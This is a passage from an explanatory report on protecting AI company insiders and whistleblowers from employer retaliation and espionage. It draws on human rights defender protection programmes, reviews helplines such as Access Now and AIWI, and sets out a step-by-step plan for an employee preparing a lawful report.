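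AI company employees also hold valuable secrets under contract, while a defender's information usually comes from victims who want it made public. As a result, something that is a capacity for a defender can be a vulnerability for an employee. One Eastern European defender told Rimmer that when someone is in danger, all the other activists mention that person to every influential visitor, because being well known offers protection. An employee who sought this kind of publicity before filing a report would lose their anonymity and might breach a confidentiality agreement. Similarly, copying documents to a personal device puts the evidence out of the employer's reach but makes the company's secrets easier for a spy to steal.

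An employer may both threaten and protect an employee, and the formula has no obvious place for an actor that does both. Two other tools for defenders, both in Protection International's manual, handle this better. One is a chart of forces that help or hinder a group, with a separate box for those whose direction is unknown. The other is a grid in which a group lists everyone who influences its safety, along with their aims and their relations with one another. The manual also warns against treating a government as one actor, since its defence and foreign ministries may disagree about defenders. An employee could divide a company in the same way into its security team, lawyers, safety managers and board.

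Defenders have long had to decide how to deal with police who might protect or harm them. Some refuse all contact. An African defender told Rimmer that their group met only senior officers, and only formally, so that nobody would mistake its members for informers. A group in the Americas chose one person, who already knew the police commissioner, to speak for all its organisations. An AI company employee could similarly limit contact with the security team, for example by forwarding a suspicious email from a work account without offering a personal phone for inspection. The team would still get much of what it needs to catch a spy, but it would miss anything on the phone.

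There are also too few AI cases to estimate how often each attack happens. Rimmer tells defenders to judge probability from the history of attacks on people like them. That history is long and terrible in some countries, but around AI companies it consists of a few disputed dismissals, one group of subpoenas and some small phishing campaigns, so anyone who rates a threat as 3 could reasonably have chosen 2 or 4.

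One way around this problem is to calculate each score twice, with a low and a high threat rating, and see whether the decision changes. The watchdog's phishing risk scores 2 × 4 ÷ 2 = 4 with a threat of 2, and 8 with a threat of 4. Passkeys are cheap enough to be worth having in either case. A bodyguard would be worth paying for only at the top of the scale, so that decision should wait for better evidence.

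### University researchers and security researchers

Two other professions offer a check on these conclusions, because their members hold valuable knowledge and work with strangers. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a report on the security of university AI research in April 2025. The dangers include espionage, theft and "duplicitous collaboration", in which a research partner has hidden aims, according to Say's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the states of concern.

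Safety work can be worth stealing. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* gives the example of tools that detect misuse of AI systems, which a thief could study to learn how to avoid detection. An evaluator's tests may be valuable for the same reason, so even researchers who never see model weights may have files that a thief would want.

Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), an announcement by one of the institutions behind the Turing report, says that awareness of the risks is inconsistent and that researchers have little incentive to follow the government's existing guidance. Similarly, in the SAFETAG evaluation, organisations ignored about half of what auditors recommended. *State threats and universities*, a collection of British case studies, points out that universities also have to balance openness against security. AI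 safety researchers must do the same, since they need outside experts to check their work. But the Turing report is about foreign states stealing research, so it is little help to a researcher whose adversary is their own institution.

Security researchers, who study hackers and software flaws, are a closer match to AI researchers. In January 2021 Google reported that North Korean hackers had posed as fellow researchers, using a technical blog and social media accounts. The hackers offered to collaborate on studying software flaws, then sent a project file containing malware. Some of the targets fell for it despite being experts in this kind of attack.

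In 2025 SentinelOne, a security company that tracks Chinese and North Korean hackers, reported that both had targeted it. A group with links to China had broken into a firm that handled equipment for SentinelOne's staff. SentinelOne also linked more than 1,000 job applications, made under about 360 false identities, to North Korea. Some were for the team that studies such operations. An AI evaluator's threat model should therefore include suppliers and job applicants, as well as strangers who send enticing files.

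Security researchers deal with these dangers by opening unfamiliar files on isolated machines and publishing warnings for their competitors, and AI evaluators could do the same. But a security company normally wants its researchers to expose the hackers they study, so its interests mostly match theirs. Neither profession is a good test of the AI employee's central problem, which is that their interests may conflict with their employer's.

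### Whether corporate security is enough

A security chief at a frontier AI company could fairly argue that its employees do not need these methods. The company has specialists, managed laptops and staff who watch for attacks, and it has as much reason as its employees to stop a spy. OpenAI's filters kept SweetSpecter's emails out of employees' work inboxes without any employee drawing up a threat model. Employees who invent their own precautions may move files to less secure places or hide incidents that the company needs to know about. Threat modelling can also frighten people, as some SAFETAG audits did.

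This argument is mostly right about work accounts and foreign spies. An employee is very unlikely to protect a company laptop better than the company does, and shouldn't try. But the argument fails for personal email, which SweetSpecter also targeted, and for assets that matter to the employee but not to the company, above all their identity as the source of a report.

The argument doesn't apply to the watchdog and applies only partly to the evaluator, whose employer may have ten staff and no security department. The developer protects the accounts it provides but has no duty to protect the evaluator's other clients or unpublished criticism.

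An employee can sensibly rely on the company to protect its own secrets and keep a short personal plan for everything else. The plan should cover personal accounts, a lawyer and the people who would suffer if the employee's messages became public. It should not involve taking company files home or weakening any of the company's protections. These limits avoid making a spy's work easier, and they make the precautions easier to explain if the company later asks about them.

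## How protection programmes are designed and run

A protection programme is a standing service that gives people under threat help they could not arrange alone, which may include technical support at any hour, money for a lawyer or a few months in another country. The established programmes serve human rights defenders, journalists and activists. Most take people through similar stages: first contact, an assessment, basic security, stronger measures for a few, legal and psychological help, emergency response, and an end to the support. Services for insiders at AI companies are newer and much smaller.

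### First contact

The digital-rights group Access Now runs a free helpline for civil society. According to the group's *Acknowledging report*, staff in Manila, Tunis and San José, Costa Rica, cover the full 24 hours in three eight-hour shifts. Each email opens a numbered case. The helpline promises a reply within two hours, so the system alerts the shift leaders if nobody has answered after 60 minutes, and the director after 90.

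Access Now's *How to report an incident* asks people to leave sensitive details out of an unencrypted first email. Staff then set up a secure channel and discuss what the person needs. They also ask trusted partners to confirm a newcomer's email address and organisation, which catches impostors and limits the service to its intended users.

The identity check would be a serious obstacle for an AI company employee who has told nobody about a planned report, because they would have to reveal their employer to the helpline and perhaps to a partner organisation that knows their colleagues. A lawyer or support group could ask for help on the employee's behalf. Such requests are common. Partner organisations sent the helpline 41% of its cases in 2020, according to *10,000 cases* (Bedoya, Carbone and Cheng, 2021).

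Corporate staff are not the helpline's usual clients, and academics and researchers made up only 1.9% of the people it helped between 2013 and 2020. An evaluator at a nonprofit or the head of a watchdog would be a much more typical client.

### Assessment and basic measures

Protection programmes assess which threats a person faces before recommending tools. When assessing organisations, Access Now's staff draw on SAFETAG, an audit method for small human rights groups. Bedoya and colleagues found that preventive cases took six weeks on average, while cases involving an attack already under way took about four.

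Most people ask for help late. Access Now's *Visualizing the Digital Security Helpline's recent impact* (2024) reports 3,709 requests in 2023, and 82% of that year's cases involved an incident already under way, up from two-thirds between 2013 and 2020. Help at that stage can still recover a stolen account, but it can't restore a whistleblower's anonymity. Access Now therefore advises people to set up a secure channel with the helpline before an emergency.

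Protection programmes recommend similar basic measures. *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises using unique passwords and a second login step, installing updates promptly and replacing devices that no longer receive them. It names politics, academia, journalism and law as fields whose members may interest foreign states. *High-Risk Communities*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, similarly covers activists, journalists, academics and civil society staff whose identity or work makes them targets. Neither agency lists AI company staff, but these staff meet the NCSC's test of having access to sensitive information that a state might want.

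CISA issued its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) after hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into telecommunications companies. According to the guidance, the hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people. A call record doesn't include the conversation itself, but it can show that an employee phoned a newspaper.

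An encrypted app avoids creating that record, but attackers have found ways around encryption. The Hacker News' *CISA Warns of Active Spyware Campaigns* (2025) describes attackers who persuade people to scan a QR code that links the attacker's device to the victim's messaging account, which lets the attacker read new messages as they arrive. CISA said the targets included civil society groups as well as officials. The NCSC (2026) recommends regularly checking which devices are linked to an account, which takes about a minute.

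Official advice of this kind assumes that employees can trust their employer. The NCSC tells people at high risk to keep their work on devices their employer manages, and to tell the employer's IT staff if they click on something suspicious, even on a personal device. This is good advice against a foreign spy, but it could expose a whistleblower. An employee who keeps company accounts off their personal phone can report work incidents to the company and take personal ones to an independent helpline without leaving the company at risk.

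The NCSC's 2026 advice gives some support to both sides of OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed in October. The NCSC recommends disappearing messages on personal accounts, which supports Tomek Korbak's view that they are ordinary good practice. But the NCSC also tells people to use their employer's messaging service for work, follow the employer's policies and respect any duty to keep records, which supports OpenAI's objection to Signal.

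### Stronger measures for a few

Google and Apple both offer strict settings for people who expect targeted attacks. CISA's *Cybersecurity Resources for High-Risk Communities* lists both, but CISA does not endorse any product on the list. The settings cost nothing beyond the price of the device, but they make the device less convenient to use.

Google's Advanced Protection Program requires a passkey or security key to log in on a new device. It also stops most outside apps from reading a user's Gmail and stored files, which would hinder hackers who ask journalists to approve an app. The main drawback is that someone who loses their keys may wait days to get back into the account.

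Apple's Lockdown Mode blocks most types of message attachments, some web features and FaceTime calls from strangers. It also prevents anyone from enrolling the phone in an employer's management system, but a phone that is already enrolled stays managed. An employee should check for a management profile before relying on Lockdown Mode, since it can't make an employer's phone private.

Britain's NCSC has launched two further services for election candidates and officials. According to SC Magazine UK, one warns users who try to visit a website the NCSC knows to be malicious and blocks the connection. The other alerts people when the NCSC detects malicious activity on their personal accounts. Users have to trust a government agency with some information about themselves, which may deter a researcher who worries about that government.

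Physical protection costs more. Front Line Defenders' *Annual Report 2025* lists the amounts of several grants. A women's and children's rights group in Indonesia received €1,500 for an office camera system, secure phones, private internet connections, security keys and bags that block phone signals. A Cameroonian defender who was robbed by unknown attackers after speaking to the media received €4,623 for cameras and reinforced doors and windows. The organisation awarded 1,331 grants worth €3.9 million in 2025, or about €2,940 each. The average grant would pay for a day or two of bodyguards at the prices in the EA Forum guide.

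Temporary relocation is the most common form of help. It was part of 43% of Front Line Defenders' grants, and Civil Rights Defenders' *Emergency Fund support for human rights defenders* (2026) reports that it made up 42% of the fund's support. Relocation helps someone who fears arrest or assault at home, but it does little against a subpoena or a leak investigation. A sudden move could also draw unwanted attention to an employee who is preparing a report. AI researchers are most likely to need relocation if they lose a visa along with a job.

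### Legal and psychological help

Legal aid accounted for 16% of the support from Civil Rights Defenders, and psychological and social support for 10%. AI insiders probably need a different mix, because their most likely adversary is an employer acting through contracts and lawyers. A programme for them should offer legal advice early, before the person copies a document or sends a report.

Psychological help also has to be confidential. The EA Forum guide recommends licensed therapists over community coaches because therapists have a legal duty of confidentiality. Front Line Defenders keeps a list of practitioners with relevant experience and languages, and brings some defenders and their families to Dublin to recover. One Mexican guest said the stay let them rest and then "continue the struggle but from a safe place". A whistleblower waiting for a court date may need support for much longer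 than one stay.

### Emergencies and the end of support

Front Line Defenders runs a 24-hour hotline and says its emergency grants can arrive within 48 hours. In 2025 it approved 31% of its 203 emergency grants (about 63) within that time, and payment may have come later. People who might have to leave home at short notice would therefore be safer with some savings they can access immediately.

People who suspect spyware need a forensic laboratory, which few general helplines have. CISA lists Amnesty International's Security Lab, which accepts requests from activists and journalists, and Citizen Lab, which may examine the phones of civil society members who have received a spyware warning. A corporate employee might not qualify for help from either lab and should ask about eligibility before an emergency.

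Programmes also have to end their support at some point, and this rarely coincides with the end of a whistleblower's problems. Bedoya and colleagues report that the average helpline case lasts four and a half weeks. According to AIWI, Tesla whistleblower Lukasz Krupski's case began in 2021 and is ongoing. A programme for AI insiders therefore needs a lawyer who will stay for years, even if the technical help ends after a month.

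In a careful exit, the client regains control of any accounts the programme set up, returns borrowed devices and learns whom to call if the danger comes back. The programme deletes what it no longer needs, unless a lawsuit is likely and the law requires it to keep the material.

Funding cuts can end support early. Front Line Defenders has documented more than €45 million in lost funding for defenders' protection since 2024 and estimates that cuts across the sector exceed $250 million a year. Civil Rights Defenders helped 57% more people in 2025 than in 2024, with less funding. Clients should keep their own copies of their legal papers in case a programme closes.

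### Help for AI insiders

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, explained on The Cognitive Revolution that insiders start by opening a tool called Third Opinion in the Tor browser, which hides their location. They ask about a concern without revealing confidential information or naming their employer. AIWI helps them refine the question and chooses independent experts with them, then puts the question to the experts and passes back the answers. AIWI has paid or invited outsiders to attack the tool, and it publishes their reports. Insiders should not use Tor on a work laptop or office network, where it would stand out.

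Third Opinion suits someone who does not know whether a worrying test result is serious. It works less well when the facts are unusual, because a question about a rare technique may reveal the company even if it names nobody. Some of the best-qualified experts also work for frontier AI companies or advise them.

If the answers do not settle the matter, AIWI helps the insider find a free lawyer. It has also given specially secured devices to some people at risk. By March 2026, AIWI was directing people to organisations that offer grants for legal defence.

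The organisations AIWI works with are all nonprofits that depend on donations and grants:

- Psst, an American group that focuses on technology workers, lets people deposit an encrypted account of a concern. Its lawyers can look for others with the same concern, so that nobody has to come forward alone.
- The Signals Network supports whistleblowers with lawyers, counselling and practical help, including people who speak to the press.
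- The Government Accountability Project offers legal help and advice across many industries.
- Whistleblower Aid provides lawyers and represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen.

AIWI was referring people to the first three in August 2025, and Whistleblower Aid supported AIWI's campaign for published company policies. Psst's co-founder Amber Scorah was still writing publicly about AI whistleblowers after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. Given the state of funding, an employee should ask any of these groups who pays for it and whether it is taking new cases before relying on it.

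Security help made for AI safety groups is harder to find. The EA Forum guide credits a cybersecurity firm that serves AI safety and governance professionals but does not name it. The guide also announced More Light, a support group that was still looking for co-founders. A small AI nonprofit can use general services. CISA lists free website protection from Cloudflare, a Yubico programme that gives security keys to people at risk, and a membership network that shares warnings among American nonprofits.

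### Design choices and their costs

A support group needs to be independent of the employer, including in its funding. In 2021 Access Now's helpline listed Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter among its donors, alongside governments and foundations. There is no sign that donors see cases. Bedoya and colleagues say the helpline works with technology companies to resolve some cases, so good relations with them probably help clients. But a Google employee should ask, before giving any details, whether the helpline would need to contact Google.

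Programmes can also depend on governments for money. The Digital Defenders Partnership, an emergency fund for human rights defenders hosted by the Dutch nonprofit Hivos, receives about €3.5 million a year from seven governments (Ferro, Gsenger and Wagner, 2022, *External Mid-Term Evaluation of Digital Defenders Partnership*). This makes it independent of technology companies but could worry someone whose adversary is one of those governments. Having several funders, none of them indispensable, is safer than depending on either companies or governments, though it takes more work to maintain.

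Independence also has a practical drawback. A company's security team can check the company's logs and may recognise an attack within minutes, whereas an outside helpline has only what the client shows it.

A group can't lose or hand over information it never had, so Third Opinion protects clients by refusing confidential details. But a group that knows little can't easily check a client's story, notice that two clients work for the same manager, or prove later that it gave good advice. A spy or company investigator could also pose as an insider. Access Now's identity check reduces that risk but takes away the client's anonymity, while AIWI accepts more of the risk and limits what an impostor could learn.

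Advice on documents has to keep the client within the law. The safest general rule is to leave files where they are and ask a lawyer which ones the client can legally disclose, and to whom. The EA Forum guide instead describes giving an encrypted archive to some friends and the password to others, so that the information survives if something happens to its owner. This would make the information hard to suppress, but it could breach a confidentiality agreement and would give a foreign spy several new people to approach. Conversations with a lawyer are confidential, but giving the lawyer copied material does not make the copying lawful.

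The rule puts the whistleblower at a disadvantage because the company keeps the evidence and may delete it on an ordinary schedule before any official asks for it. A lawyer can sometimes reduce that risk by acting quickly, since officials can demand that a company preserve its records.

A support group becomes a more attractive target as it succeeds, because it learns the names of insiders at several companies. Nathan Labenz guessed on The Cognitive Revolution that only a few dozen people would ever seriously consider raising an alarm about frontier AI. If most of them went to one group, its case list would be more useful to an investigator or a spy than any single employee's phone.

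Groups can limit this danger by giving each case to one or two people, storing cases separately and keeping no master list of real names. Referrals need the same care. In 2020 the Access Now helpline referred about 21% of its 2,111 cases to partners. Each referral may have brought better help, but it also gave another organisation information to protect. Clients can ask to pass the information on themselves, which takes longer but lets them decide what the new organisation learns.

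### A plan for the employee preparing a report

The hypothetical safety researcher in the previous section, who plans to write to California's attorney general, faces a much greater risk from exposure by the company than from a spy. The order below reflects that.

1. Keep the report off every company system, and otherwise work as usual. This costs nothing and closes the easiest route to exposure. The logs already show which files the employee opened for work, but a sudden search for more evidence would stand out.
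2. Prepare one private channel. It should run on a device the employer has never managed, with current software, a passkey on the email account and no unknown linked devices. This comes before the search for a lawyer, since the first message to a lawyer is itself revealing. A cheap second phone, kept at home and used for nothing else, also makes it easier to answer a request to inspect the usual one.
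3. Find a lawyer who is free to act against the company. The EA Forum guide sensibly suggests getting written confirmation that the firm has no conflict of interest before describing the case. The lawyer can say whether the company's conduct breaks a law, which office should receive the report and what deadlines apply. A mistake on any of these could cost the employee legal protection, so nothing should go to an official, an evaluator or a journalist first.
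4. Leave the documents in place until the lawyer has advised. The employee can tell the lawyer from memory which records exist, roughly when someone wrote them and who holds them. An official with legal powers can then ask for the right ones.
5. Count how many people know each fact in the draft. If 60 people saw a test result but only three heard a manager dismiss it, including the remark shrinks the list of suspects from 60 to three. The lawyer can leave it out, write the rest in their own words and offer the detail later if the official needs it.
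6. Arrange money, immigration advice and emotional support before filing. A dismissal can end a salary, health insurance and the right to stay in the country within weeks. One trusted friend and a therapist are enough at this stage, because every additional person who knows could reveal the secret by accident.
7. Decide in advance what to do if investigators ask for a phone, the company dismisses the employee or a hacking warning arrives. Refusing to unlock a phone could cost the job, while agreeing could expose the report, and few people can weigh that calmly in a meeting. The lawyer should explain the choice beforehand. Once an investigation begins, the employee should not delete anything without asking the lawyer.
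8. Pay for relocation or bodyguards only in response to a specific threat, and report the threat to the police. These measures cost far more than the others and do nothing to stop the company from tracing the report.

An employee with little time should do the first three steps and let the lawyer decide when to do the rest. Someone who has already drafted the report on a work laptop should tell the lawyer at once and leave the file alone, since deleting it would create another record and might destroy evidence.

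The plan delays the warning by days or weeks. If the employee believes people are in immediate danger, the lawyer may advise reporting at once and accepting a greater chance of exposure.

### What evaluations measure

Most published evaluations rely on clients' own reports of whether the help made them feel safer. Among people who answered Front Line Defenders' follow-up survey, 99% said a grant had improved their security, though 13% said it had done so only slightly. The organisation also reports that 90% could continue their work in some capacity, but only 38% said they had resumed work normally.

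Surveys like this miss people the organisation can no longer reach, who may be the ones its help failed. Grateful recipients may also hesitate to criticise an organisation they might need again. The survey is still useful evidence that grants solve practical problems, because recipients know whether a new lock or a paid lawyer let them return to work.

Open Briefing, a nonprofit that gives activists security and wellbeing support, received 774 calls for help in 2025. According to its *Our impact*, clients rated their own risk 10% lower after receiving support and their capacity to manage it 38% higher. The drop in rated risk is hard to interpret, because good advice can also raise people's estimate of their risk by alerting them to dangers they had overlooked.

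An independent evaluation of Open Briefing reached a similar conclusion after three months of research. *Sharing the findings of our external impact evaluation and our management response* quotes its finding that the main long-term effect was to restore people's confidence and ability to act, not to eliminate risk. The evaluators also heard about delays and overly technical digital advice. Open Briefing replied that it has to put urgent cases first and that it had since rebuilt its digital team.

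Ferro and colleagues' evaluation of the Digital Defenders Partnership relied heavily on interviews with staff, donors, partners and people who had received help. They found that the grants met many of the recipients' needs, but that approval and payment should be faster and application information simpler. They chose their first 14 interviewees, all staff, partners or donors, from a list supplied by the programme's own evaluation officer. The *Evaluation Report* from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs covers Front Line Defenders' programme from 2022 to 2025, including its work on digital and business-related threats.

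The Open Briefing and Front Line Defenders figures do not compare clients with similar people who received no help. A fair comparison would be difficult, since it would be unethical to refuse to relocate a person in danger for an experiment. Programmes could still learn something by comparing people who got help quickly with those who waited, provided the wait did not depend on how serious the danger was.

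As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an evaluation of a support service for AI insiders. Such a service could record whether the employer identified each client, whether the client kept their job and whether an official acted on the report. Publishing the results would be harder, because if a service announced that one of its five clients had lost a job that year, colleagues could probably guess who it was.
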